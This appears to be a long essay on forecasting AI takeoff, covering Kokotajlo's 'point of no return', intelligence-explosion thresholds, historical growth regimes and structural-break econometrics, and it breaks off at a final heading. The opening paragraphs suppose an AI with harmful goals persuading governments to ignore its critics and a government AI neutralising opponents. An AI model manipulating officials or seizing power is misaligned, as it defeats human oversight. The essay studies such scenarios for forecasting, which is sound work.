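Daniel Kokotajlo objects to Christiano's criterion for a different reason. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that the important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. World output may not start to accelerate until years later. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than human workers, and companies have to design new products, build factories and overcome established competitors. A single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run could not speed up the whole economy, but it might be enough to make one political faction dominant. An AI with harmful goals might not even need to take power. If it could persuade governments to ignore the small number of people warning about it, its position would improve over time.

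The two measures can also diverge in the other direction. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government pools its country's computers and produces a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy, so output grows gradually for years and meets Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give people a chance to learn, whether there are many different AI systems and competing projects, whether alarm is widespread, and whether the world is already changing fast. This definition is closer to what people care about, but observers could easily disagree about whether the conditions hold.

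Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. One commenter replied that growth was already unusual by then, especially in the leading countries. The population of what is now the United Kingdom grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76% a year between 1700 and 1820. Even the first of these rates doubles a population in 500 years, and few societies had kept it up for that long. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better guide than world output, and said the example supported him less than he had thought. The reply weakens his precedent but not his AI scenarios, because in several of them AI barely affects any country's output before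 the point of no return.

Output can also lag for purely arithmetical reasons. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that an AI sector may grow steadily for years while it is too small to affect the total. A commenter on the post tested this by assuming that AI can fully replace human work and that its output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of world output then comes when AI grows from about 100% to 300% of human output. AI's rise from almost nothing has already doubled the total in the four years before that, so the takeoff is slow. But if AI output grows tenfold a year and human output by 3%, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only about an eighth as much as humans. World output has then risen by just 26% in four years, so the takeoff is fast even though the AI sector has grown at a constant rate throughout.

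### The feedback threshold

Christiano responds to the self-improvement argument that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replies with the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny difference in the rate of multiplication produces a huge difference in the result. If each neutron in a pile leads on average to 0.999 new ones, a burst of neutrons dies away, and after 10,000 generations less than one in 20,000 is left. At 1.001, the same burst grows about 22,000-fold. But doubling at that rate still takes about 700 generations, and the growth looks sudden because each generation lasts a small fraction of a second. Rounds of AI research may take weeks or months, so crossing a threshold there could be much slower.

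Economists have worked out where such a threshold would lie for AI research. A software-driven intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with a fixed stock of computer hardware and a fixed number of human researchers. AI systems do research that makes AI software more efficient, so the same hardware can do more research. But ideas tend to become harder to find, which works against the acceleration. The balance depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles.

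Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the total amount of research done so far doubles in the first year. The next doubling requires twice as much work. If efficiency has also doubled (r = 1), the systems work twice as fast and finish in another year. If efficiency has more than doubled, they finish sooner, and each later doubling is shorter than the last. In general, each doubling of total research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Growth is hyperbolic when r is above 1, while progress continues at a falling growth rate when r is below 1.

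*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a new estimate of r and compares it with estimates by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill. The last two columns of the table show the formula's results for each estimate.

| Estimate | r | Plausible range | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
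| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 13% longer | 18 years |
| Tadepalli, AI running costs and training | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 5% shorter | 8.1 years |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.20 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 16% shorter | 5.1 years |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 46% shorter | 2.2 years |

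Most of the ranges include 1, so we cannot tell from these estimates which side of the threshold AI research is on. The estimates also suggest that an intelligence explosion need not be sudden. At r = 1.07, progress accelerates without limit, but the first ten doublings take only about a fifth less time than they would at a steady pace. If r were just above the threshold, people living through an explosion would have trouble telling it from ordinary exponential growth.

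### Tadepalli's second condition

The simple condition treats research as a quantity that enough workers can always supply. Taken literally, it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible and divides research into many tasks, all of which a project needs. AI can then improve in two ways. Its efficiency rises when it does more work per unit of computing on tasks it can already perform, and its capability rises when it can perform a larger share of the tasks.

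Without enough progress in capability, the remaining human tasks hold everything back. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and computing is unlimited, research capacity is at most

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the capacity of the human researchers alone. The number σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another, and Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. On that value, research can be at most about six times as productive when AI does half the tasks, and about 370 times when it does 90%. If tasks cannot make up for one another at all (σ = 0), the limits are only two and ten times. Without enough progress in efficiency, the opposite problem arises. AI can attempt more and more tasks, but a fixed amount of AI labour has to spread itself over all of them.

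An explosion therefore requires two rates of return to exceed one. Each doubling of research must more than double both efficiency and the ceiling set by the human-only tasks. Tadepalli estimates the first return at 1.07, assuming that efficiency has doubled about 1.33 times a year and research staff 1.24 times a year. The estimate of the second uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate, and it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to humans, which gives a return of 3.45.

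All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of them from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the draws reflect how widely the published evidence varies. The share is close to half because the estimated return to efficiency is close to one and very uncertain, and slightly different inputs could change the share considerably. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

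Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of draws, which is the more robust result. Better data on how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run would remove about 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than better data on all the other inputs together. Estimates of that rate currently differ by a factor of ten. The central estimate also combines figures from mismatched periods, because Tadepalli measured growth in staff mostly since late 2022 but running costs only from April 2024 to November 2025.

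### Experiments and other bottlenecks

Human-only tasks are one bottleneck, and the need for experiments may be another. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power, and an explosion on fixed hardware could produce far more ideas than anyone could test. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and counts only what AI researchers need to think. Study findings on how easily extra research labour can replace extra computing range from not at all to quite easily.

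On fixed hardware, how far extra labour can raise research output depends on how well it substitutes for experiments. If labour and experiments contribute equally at the start and substitute for each other as poorly as tasks do in Tadepalli's central case, unlimited labour would at most triple research output. If they were slightly better substitutes, with σ equal to one, there would be no limit. Better software could also raise the limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs. The experiment bottleneck is therefore a strong reason to doubt an explosion on fixed hardware, but nobody has measured it well enough to rule out an explosion.

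Other omissions in Tadepalli's model may lead it to understate the chance of an explosion. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only more efficient at that task, although some forecasters expect such judgement to drive an explosion. The model also assumes that humans always keep some share of the tasks, so it cannot describe research that AI has fully automated.

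*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommends watching how far AI has automated AI research. This could give planners more warning than world output can. Sarma and colleagues regard it as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains, and suggest that governments revisit their assumptions if the automated share passes 50%. In Tadepalli's central case, most of the possible speed-up lies beyond that point, so the signal could come early enough to be useful. But only AI companies are well placed to measure it, and Sarma and colleagues expect them to hesitate to share the figures for fear of competitors and regulators.

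## A break that changes the rules of growth

If AI could do all of its own research, a company that wanted more research would buy computers instead of hiring people. Progress might be faster or slower than before, but it would depend on computers rather than human researchers. This shift is a change of regime, or a change in the rules of growth.

After a jump, a forecaster can move the old trend line up, and after a gear shift, draw a steeper one. Extrapolating from the trend still works in both cases. After a change of regime, extrapolation is no longer justified, because the relations that produced the trend no longer hold. The old line may still give the right figure, but only by luck, and it is likely to mislead anyone who asks what would happen if an input changed. In England before 1800, for example, a larger population tended to mean lower wages. Yet between 1820 and 1870, the population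 of the United Kingdom rose by 48% while output per hour of work rose by 78%, according to figures in *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998).

### Rules and curves

The rules can change without a break in the curve, and the curve can break without a change in the rules.

| | The curve does not break | The curve breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The rules stay the same | Memory chips go from one bit to a million in about twenty years | The *Great Eastern* weighs five times as much as any earlier ship |
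| The rules change | Land loses most of its importance in the American economy, 1870 to 1990 | Britain escapes the limits of land after about 1800 |

The memory chip example comes from Utterback's *Radical Innovation* (1993). Engineers made the millionfold gain, about one doubling a year, through many small improvements to the same kind of product. The *Great Eastern* had little effect on how others built ships, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

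A break in the curve can even be evidence that the old rules still hold. Hansen and Prescott report that between 1410 and 1510, generations after the Black Death, England's population was still about a third below its earlier trend and real wages were more than 50% above normal. This large departure is what one would expect if land was scarce and labour had become scarcer still. As the population recovered, the wage gain disappeared, and the average real wage in the late eighteenth century was the same as in 1264.

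The American case is the reverse. Farmland was worth 88% of a year's national output in 1870 and 9% in 1990. Over the same period, electricity, the chemical industry and computers transformed production. Yet income per head kept growing at about 2% a year for more than a century, as the economist Matt Clancy points out in *The Great Inflection*, a debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Farmland had once limited the economy and now hardly mattered, but nobody could have learned this from the growth rate.

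### How land stopped limiting income

Hansen and Prescott explain the British case with a model that they published in its final form in 2002. In the model, people can produce the same good on farms or in factories:

farm output = A × K^0.1 × N^0.6 × L^0.3

factory output = B × K^0.4 × N^0.6

Here K is capital, N is the number of workers, L is land, A is farm productivity and B is factory productivity. Land is fixed, so doubling workers and capital raises farm output by only 62%. It doubles factory output, because factories need no land.

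At first factories are too unproductive to be worth building, and everyone farms. Farm productivity rises by 3.2% in each generation of 35 years. Population then grows by 11%, which brings income per head back to its old level, as in Kremer's model. Meanwhile, knowledge that would be useful in factories accumulates, and B rises by 52% a generation. Factories become profitable once

B > (r / 0.4)^0.4 × (w / 0.6)^0.6

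where r is the cost of renting capital and w is the wage. The right-hand side measures how expensive capital and labour are. In the farming economy neither price changes, so the right-hand side stays still while B keeps rising, and B must eventually overtake it. If B starts at a tenth of the necessary level, it needs five and a half generations, or about 190 years. Until then, output, wages and rents behave just as they would if factories were impossible.

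Within three generations of the first factories opening, farms use less than 1% of the economy's labour and capital. Growth in income per head accelerates at first, then settles towards a steady 2% a year. A larger population no longer holds living standards down, because land no longer limits production.

Hansen and Prescott stress that the structure of their economy never changes. The same two equations hold throughout, and the only difference is which of them people use. Whether the rules changed depends on whether "rules" means those equations or the relation between population and wages, which a forecaster of the time could observe and which broke down. Someone who knew both equations could have predicted the break, but only by knowing the productivity of factories that nobody had yet built, which economic statistics don't record. A cause that builds up gradually can therefore change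 the observed relation abruptly.

The least convincing part of Hansen and Prescott's model is that factory knowledge improves by 1.2% a year for centuries while nobody uses it, since inventors usually learn from machines in operation. Hansen and Prescott also take this growth as given, and they use historical data to set how births respond to income instead of explaining the response. In their model the transition is inevitable but can come earlier or later. They suggest that institutions and policy may explain why industry took off in England before China, which may have had more useful knowledge.

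Some earlier models, including one by the economist Robert Lucas, treat stagnation and modern growth as two separate stable states. An economy moves from the first to the second only if something outside the model raises the return on education. Galor (2005), in *Unified Growth Theory*, instead looks for the cause inside the stagnant, or Malthusian, economy. Collins, in *Galor's Unified Growth Theory*, describes the Malthusian state as "a dynamic process leading to its own end". A larger population speeds up technological progress even while income per head stays flat. Eventually technology changes fast enough to make education valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each, and income per head starts to grow.

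The two theories imply different warning signs. An observer who believed Hansen and Prescott would try to measure the productivity of methods that were not yet worth using. Galor's *Multiple Growth Regimes* links the thresholds to changes in the rates of technological progress, population growth and education rather than to any particular level of income, so an observer who believed him would watch those rates. Neither observer would learn much from income per head, although the break eventually appears there.

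### When labour stops being the limit

In the proposed AI case, human labour limits growth, as land once did. Nobody can quickly double the number of workers, but companies can build more computers. If computers could do everything that workers do, output would no longer depend on the number of people.

Partial automation might change much less. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI takes over tasks that account for 50 of them. If AI does those tasks ten times as fast, the project takes 55 days. Even if AI does them instantly, the project still takes 50 days, because people have to do the remaining tasks at the old speed. Clancy adds that when different people work on the tasks at the same time, as on an assembly line, automating half the tasks doesn't speed up the work until the displaced workers retrain and help with the rest.

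In this example, extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage of work on another, so the elasticity of substitution (σ in Tadepalli's model) is zero. If the elasticity were 0.5, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks could at most quadruple output. If it were 1, output could increase without limit.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones work out what this implies for the growth rate, starting with a model by the economist Joseph Zeira in which the elasticity is 1. If technology improves by 1% a year, income per head grows by 1% divided by the share of tasks that machines cannot do. Growth is 2% when machines do half the tasks, 4% when they do three quarters and 10% when they do nine tenths. Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, but American growth did not rise like this during the twentieth century.

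Aghion and colleagues therefore prefer an elasticity below 1. In that case, automated goods become cheap and people spend a falling share of their income on them, so most spending goes to the tasks that still need workers. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, yet growth is steady and workers still receive about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and stay expensive.

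Their results for different kinds of automation are as follows.

| What machines take over | Elasticity of substitution | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| A constant fraction of the remaining production tasks each year | below 1 | steady |
| A larger share of research tasks, once | below 1 | faster for a time, then back to the old rate |
| A constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year | below 1 | steady, at a higher rate |
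| Half of production tasks and half of research tasks | 1 | can reach a singularity |
| All production tasks | any | keeps accelerating |
| All research tasks | any | reaches a singularity if existing ideas help produce new ones |

Automating research can raise productivity growth. Suppose that, for a given number of researchers, the flow of new ideas is proportional to the square root of the existing stock, so that productivity grows twice as fast as the number of researchers. If that number grows by 1% a year, productivity grows by 2% a year. If automation also lets researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, adding another 1% a year to their effective number, productivity grows by 4% a year. This gear shift lasts only as long as the automation continues.

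In the fourth row, machines do only half the tasks, as in the 100-day project, but output can become infinite in a finite time. With the same square-root rule for ideas, this happens if a 1% increase in knowledge raises output by more than 0.5%. The difference between a doubling and a singularity comes entirely from how well tasks can substitute for one another. The number of tasks AI can do is therefore not enough to predict its effect on growth.

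Full automation could also raise growth less than expected. New ideas may become so hard to find that research slows down, whether people or machines do it. AI might be a better fisherman, but it "would not change what is in the pond", as Aghion and colleagues put it. Physical limits may also hold back some essential tasks. Computers became about a hundred billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, while the laws of thermodynamics left power stations much less room to improve. If every invention still needed some human research, very rapid progress could make that research unprofitable, because a newer invention would replace each one before it had earned anything.

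### The dispute over explosive growth

In their debate in the spring of 2023, Clancy and Besiroglu defined explosive growth as at least ten times the annual growth rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. For income per head, that means about 20% a year, so a decade of it would equal some ninety years of growth at the usual rate. Assuming that AI can do the vast majority of the tasks people now do, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20%.

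Besiroglu argues that electricity and computers did not restart the old feedback between people and ideas because neither could fully replace a worker, unlike AI that could do all of a worker's job. Clancy accepts that full automation could have this effect, but he thinks partial automation would look much like the past. If machines take over 1% of the remaining research tasks each year while each task becomes 1% harder, the freed workers are just enough to keep progress steady. He says machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators, and growth did not speed up.

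Besiroglu replies that a few bottlenecks are not enough to prevent an explosion. He thinks AI could raise output by a factor of ten to a hundred even if it could never do a quarter of all tasks. The limit would be a factor of four under the simple bottleneck of the 100-day project. A factor of ten requires an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.4, and a factor of a hundred requires about 0.7. His estimate therefore depends on tasks substituting for one another fairly well, though less well than in Zeira's model.

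A rise of this kind would be a level effect, however large, and whether people called it explosive would depend on how long it took. A tenfold increase adds about 26% a year to output if it takes ten years, about 5% if it takes fifty, and 2.3% if it takes a century. Besiroglu expects it to be quick because one AI system can learn many tasks at once, whereas engineers had to design each older machine separately, and because companies can expand computing power much faster than a workforce. He also expects investors to concentrate on the remaining bottlenecks, since those would be the most valuable tasks to automate. Clancy answers that investors have always had this incentive, and that growth stayed near 2% even as wages and research spending rose throughout the twentieth century.

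Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, gives reasons to expect a slower change. American industry took about fifty years to switch from steam power to electricity, and automatic machines took nearly a century to replace hand-operated telephone switchboards. Companies also have to reorganise their work, and data centres need permits. Rinehart concludes that explosive growth would require businesses and consumers to adapt at once and without friction. That would be true of an infinite growth rate, but not of a tenfold increase over ten or fifteen years. His examples are much better evidence against a rapid transition than against a large one.

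The record of steady growth is good evidence about AI that takes over tasks one by one, but much weaker evidence about AI that can do everything, since no earlier technology came close to that. Clancy doubts that economic models are reliable so far outside experience, and this uncertainty applies to both kinds of forecast. The two men agree that explosive growth would need either much faster automation or complete automation, so they mostly disagree about whether AI will bring one of these.

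### Changes of rules inside an industry

A new technology can change the rules for a single industry, whether or not it changes them for the whole economy. In 1986 the management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson defined a technological discontinuity as an advance so great that older technologies can no longer compete, however much their makers improve them. *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (Rothaermel and Hill, 2005) quotes their distinction between competence-enhancing discontinuities, which build on the know-how of firms already in the industry, and competence-destroying ones, which require new skills and knowledge.

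The fan-assisted jet engine enhanced competence because its makers could apply what they knew about earlier jets. Quartz watches destroyed competence because skill with springs and gears was no use in making them. Glassmaking went through several such changes. A machine that made glass cylinders replaced skilled blowers, and a later one drew flat sheets directly from a tank. The float process then required knowledge of the molten metal the glass rests on.

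Tushman and Anderson tested their ideas on American airlines, cement makers and minicomputer manufacturers. They predicted that competence-destroying changes would bring in new firms and drive out old ones, while competence-enhancing changes would strengthen the leading firms and discourage newcomers. The data supported these predictions, according to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*. The evidence was narrow, because the study covered only three industries and the airlines had no competence-destroying change.

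Utterback later combined their cases with others to get 46 discontinuities.

| Effect on existing skills | Cases | From outside the industry | From inside | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys them | 29 | 23 | 4 | 2 |
| Enhances them | 17 | 4 | 10 | 3 |

The pattern is strong, but the sample includes some of the cases that suggested the idea, so it is not an independent test. Researchers may also be more likely to say that a change destroyed old skills when they already know that the old firms lost. Utterback himself doubted that a larger and more representative sample would give such neat results.

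The size of a technical advance is a poor guide to its effect on firms. Utterback describes Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark's study of the machines that align patterns on silicon chips. Over five generations of these machines, designers changed how the components fitted together, often in fairly minor ways. No firm that led in one generation was prominent in the next. A graph of performance might have shown only modest steps, even though firms needed different knowledge each time.

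Established firms may do well even when a new technology makes their technical skills worthless. Rothaermel and Hill studied four industries over a 26-year period and found broad support for the view that the outcome depends on what else a firm needs to sell the new product. Electronic calculators needed little servicing and ordinary office shops could sell them, so the makers of mechanical calculators had nothing to offer the newcomers. Drug companies were better placed when biotechnology arrived because they had specialised assets that the new firms needed, and many formed partnerships with those firms.

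### Thresholds that can be crossed back

Some changes of regime reverse when their cause does, and others persist. Suppose a machine that replaces one worker costs £40 a day to buy, spread over its life, and £30 a day to run. A firm will buy the machine once the daily wage rises above £70. But once it owns the machine, it will not go back to hiring until the wage falls below £30. At a wage of £50, the firm may use either a worker or a machine, depending on whether it has already bought the machine. Economists call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

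When the machine wears out, the firm faces the original choice again, and at £50 it will hire a worker. The change was therefore reversible, but with a delay. It is harder to reverse if nobody has kept the skill, because the firm must then pay for training as well. A competence-destroying technology can become entrenched in this way.

In Hansen and Prescott's model, an economy can almost never cross back over the threshold, because the threshold depends on knowledge, which only grows in the model. A plague just after the first factories opened would not close them. It would raise wages but lower the return on capital, and with the parameter values they use, the two effects on the cost of factory production cancel out. Destroying half of all capital would raise that cost by 23%, but factory productivity grows by that much in about seventeen years, so even this disaster could send everyone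 back to farming only if it struck within roughly seventeen years of the first factories opening. If people could forget how to run factories, the transition would be much easier to reverse.

Aghion and colleagues also simulate a reversible change. Machines take over new tasks for thirty years, stop for thirty, and then start again, and growth rises and falls accordingly. Only the pace of automation reverses, because the tasks that machines already do remain automated during each pause.

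An economy that depended on AI labour could return to human labour if governments banned the AI systems or if chips ran short, though output would fall sharply. Returning would become harder as people stopped learning the work, and impossible if people could no longer turn the systems off. They would then be past what Kokotajlo calls the point of no return.

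## How a statistical test finds a break, and how long it needs

A jump or a gear shift must eventually appear in the growth figures, though a change of regime may not. Ordinary good and bad years also push a series off its trend, so statisticians fit one model that allows a break and one that does not, then calculate how often chance alone would produce so large a difference in fit. They call a change in the model's parameters a structural break, and its estimated date the breakpoint.

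### One equation for both kinds of break

Let y_t be the natural logarithm of the level in year t, and suppose that a break may have happened in year T. The basic regression is

y_t = a + b × t + c × D_t + d × D_t × (t − T) + e_t

where D_t is a switch that equals 0 before year T and 1 from year T on. The first two terms draw the old trend line, with height a in year 0 and slope b, which is the old growth rate. The coefficient c is the size of the jump at the breakpoint, and d is the change in slope. The error e_t is whatever the lines leave unexplained. A least-squares fit chooses the coefficients that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible.

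For the index that starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, the coefficients would be as follows.

| Series | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that jumps by 50% in year 20 | 0.030 | 0.405 | 0 |
| Output whose growth shifts to 6% in year 20 | 0.030 | 0 | 0.029 |
| Output during the change of regime | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Labour's share during the change of regime | 0 | 0 | −0.035 |

The jump of 0.405 is the logarithm of 1.5, or 13.7 years of progress in AI Impacts' measure. The last row assumes that labour's share halves at a steady rate over twenty years. The table omits hyperbolic growth because its slope changes every year and no single value of d can describe it.

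### Testing one date, or all of them

If the analyst has a date in mind before looking at the figures, the Chow test is enough. It compares S₁, the sum of squared errors around a single line, with S₂, the sum around two separate lines. S₂ can never be larger, because two lines can always imitate one, so the test has to establish whether it is smaller by more than chance would allow. With n observations and four coefficients, of which two describe the break, the test statistic is

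F = ((S₁ − S₂) / 2) / (S₂ / (n − 4))

Suppose forty annual figures give S₁ = 1.00 and S₂ = 0.80. F is then 4.5, and chance alone would produce a value that high about 2% of the time.

These odds hold only if the date comes from outside the series. An analyst who picks a date because the graph bends there has already searched the data by eye. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025) gives the example of economists who tested whether American interest-rate policy differed from one chairman of the Federal Reserve to the next. The dates of office were on record, but a high F could still reflect a change at some other time.

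*Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) traces the usual solution to Richard Quandt, who suggested in 1960 that analysts try every possible date and keep the largest F statistic. The date with the largest F statistic also gives the smallest sum of squared errors, so a single search both tests for a break and dates it. But the largest of many statistics tends to be high even when there is no break. With forty annual figures, there are about 28 dates to try. If an analyst tested one coefficient at each date against the ordinary 5% threshold, they would wrongly find a break in roughly 30% of stable series.

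In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out how much higher the threshold for significance has to be when the test searches for the date of the break. For a break in one coefficient, a statistic of 6.6 is significant at the 1% level if the date is known, but a search over dates requires 12.2, according to *Structural Breaks* (2012) by the econometrician Bruce Hansen.

The search has to leave out dates near either end, where one of the two lines would be fitted to very few points. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) lets the user choose how much to leave out, and Hansen recommends 15% at each end. In a forty-year series, that makes the latest date the search can consider about six years before the end, which makes it hard to tell whether a break has just happened. Andrews later devised a test for the end of a series, which compares the errors in the last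 few observations with those in every earlier run of the same length.

Even Andrews's thresholds can be too low for a short series. Hansen searched for a break in a seven-coefficient regression that forecasts American GDP, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest test statistic had a p-value of 0.008 under Andrews's theory, meaning that a stable relation would produce a statistic at least that large only 0.8% of the time. Hansen then used a bootstrap, which generates a thousand or more artificial series with no break but with errors like the real ones. It repeats the whole search on each series. The p-value rose to 0.106, so the break was no longer significant. Boldea and Hall recommend always using a bootstrap.

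The date of a break can be very uncertain too. Hansen's best estimate for GDP was the end of 1980. One standard method gave a 90% confidence interval from 1979 to 1982, while another gave 1981 to 2011, which covers most of the data but leaves out the best estimate. The same data contain a much clearer break in how much GDP growth fluctuates. Hansen dated it to 1983, and the first method's interval was only half a year long.

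### Looking for several breaks

Casini and Perron point out that a test for a single break has difficulty detecting two breaks when the first and last periods are alike, as with the temporary boost to growth in the Solow model.

In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published the standard method for finding several breaks. The analyst first tests no breaks against one or more, usually up to five. If the test finds any, the analyst tests one break against two, then two against three, and so on until an extra break no longer improves the fit significantly. Each test adds to the risk of a false alarm, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% threshold for each of five tests, which keeps the overall risk at or below 5%.

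Bai and Perron's program fits a model to each possible segment between breaks once, then finds the best combination of segments. This makes the method practical, because 100 observations contain only 5,050 different segments, while there are about 71 million ways to place five breaks among them.

Analysts sometimes save effort by finding one break, splitting the series there, and searching each part for another. For many regressions this eventually finds the right dates. But Casini and Perron cite a 2017 result showing that this method can fail when the breaks are in a linear trend, the case that matters most for growth, so it is safer there to estimate all the dates together.

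### Errors that last for years

These tests are most reliable when each year's error is independent of the last. But in Farmer and Lafond's random walk, every shock permanently changes the level. A few bad years in a row then put the series on a lower path, and a regression on the level may show a jump or a kink even though the process has not changed. Casini and Perron warn that strongly correlated errors distort the tests even when shocks are not permanent.

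One remedy is to run the test on yearly growth instead of the level. The shocks of a random walk are then independent, a jump becomes a single unusual year, and a gear shift becomes a change in average growth. But if the errors were already independent around the trend, using growth discards information and makes a change of slope harder to find. Econometricians have therefore designed tests for a change of slope that are valid in both cases. One takes a weighted average of the results for levels and growth.

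Analysts can just as easily make the opposite mistake, because a single break can make a stable trend look like a random walk, as Pierre Perron showed in 1989. If an analyst fits one straight line to all forty years of the gear shift from 3% to 6%, for example, the index lies above the line for the first ten years, below it for the next twenty, and above it for the last ten. It is as much as 13% below the line in the middle and 15% above it at the ends. An ordinary test for a random walk checks whether the index tends to return to the trend. Deviations this long hide any such tendency, even though the index always stays on its two true trend lines.

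The accumulated shocks of a random walk can look like a break in a stable trend. An analyst may therefore miss a real break by assuming a random walk, or find a false one by assuming a stable trend. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests that distinguish random walks from broken trends among the field's three major innovations since the mid-1980s. These tests help most with long series, because a short series may fit both models equally well.

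### Why a smooth curve seems to have a kink

Suppose growth rises steadily from 1% to 5% a year over forty years, with no noise and no break. Fitting two straight lines to log output instead of one removes about 94% of the squared error. The F statistic is about 270, far above the usual thresholds. The test correctly rejects a single straight line, but this result is easy to misread as evidence of a sudden change.

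The best breakpoint for this curve is at year 20, the middle. If growth keeps rising in the same way for another twenty years, the best breakpoint moves to year 30. A real break would stay at the same year, so repeating the search as new data arrive can help an analyst tell whether a break is real.

A more direct approach is to fit a smooth curve as well and compare it with the two lines. Comparing the fits on the same data favors the model with more coefficients, since extra coefficients can fit noise. Some criteria correct for this by adding a penalty for each extra coefficient. Boldea and Hall describe one version in which the penalty for a breakpoint is three times that for an ordinary coefficient, because being free to choose the break date makes it much easier to fit noise.

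An even better test is to set aside the last part of the series, fit both models to the rest, and compare their forecasts with what happened. In this example, the two-line model fitted to forty years of data predicts 4% growth from then on, while the smooth curve predicts an average of 5.5% over the next decade. After ten years, the curve's forecast is 20% higher, a difference that would be hard to miss. One decade may be unusual, so a careful analyst repeats the comparison from several starting dates, as Roodman did with his hyperbola.

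This method needs a reasonable amount of data from after the supposed break. If the break is recent, setting aside the last few years removes all the evidence for it, so neither model can forecast it and the analyst has to wait for new figures.

### How long a gear shift takes to show

The wait depends on the size of the change and on the noise. Suppose annual growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of σ. The average of n years then has a standard error of σ / √n, provided that the years are independent. For a rise of δ to stand two standard errors clear of a well-known old average, the number of years has to be at least

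n = (2σ / δ)²

If σ is 1.5 percentage points, a rise of 1 point takes nine years to detect. If the analyst also has to estimate the old average from an equally short span of data before the break, the variance of the difference between the two averages doubles, and the time needed doubles too. The table rounds each result up to a whole year.

| Rise in annual growth | Old average well known | Old average estimated over an equal span |
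|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36 years | 72 years |
| 1 point | 9 years | 18 years |
| 2 points | 3 years | 5 years |
| 10 points | 1 year | 1 year |

The wait depends on the square of the ratio, so halving the rise quadruples the wait. A rise of 10 points is nearly seven standard deviations, so it shows in the first annual figure.

These times are optimistic in several ways. If growth has risen by 1 point, the measured rise after nine years has only an even chance of exceeding two standard errors. An 80% chance of detection requires about 18 years, even when the old average is well known. Having to search for the date of the break raises the test's threshold at the 1% level from 6.6 to 12.2. Since the statistic grows roughly in proportion to the years since the break, detection then takes about 1.8 times as long.

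Correlated errors also lengthen the wait. If half of each year's deviation carries over into the next, the variance of a long average triples, and the wait grows from nine years to about 27. More frequent figures do not help much. If quarterly shocks are independent, quarterly growth expressed at an annual rate has a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 1.5, so the analyst needs 36 quarters, or nine years again. The wait is shorter when the economy is calmer. In Hansen's GDP regression, the variance of the errors fell from 14.8 before 1983 to 4.9 afterwards, which would cut the wait for a given shift to about a third.

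The kind of noise can matter more than its size. The calculations so far assume that a bad year lowers output permanently. Suppose instead that growth is perfectly steady and that the 1.5 points are independent errors in measuring each year's level. After growth rises by 1 point, the level is about 1% above the old trend in the first year, 2% in the second and 3% in the third. If the old trend is well known, those three figures together are enough for the estimated change in growth to exceed two standard errors. In this case more frequent measurement does help, because each figure is another independent measurement of the same trend line.

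### A simulated acceleration in AI

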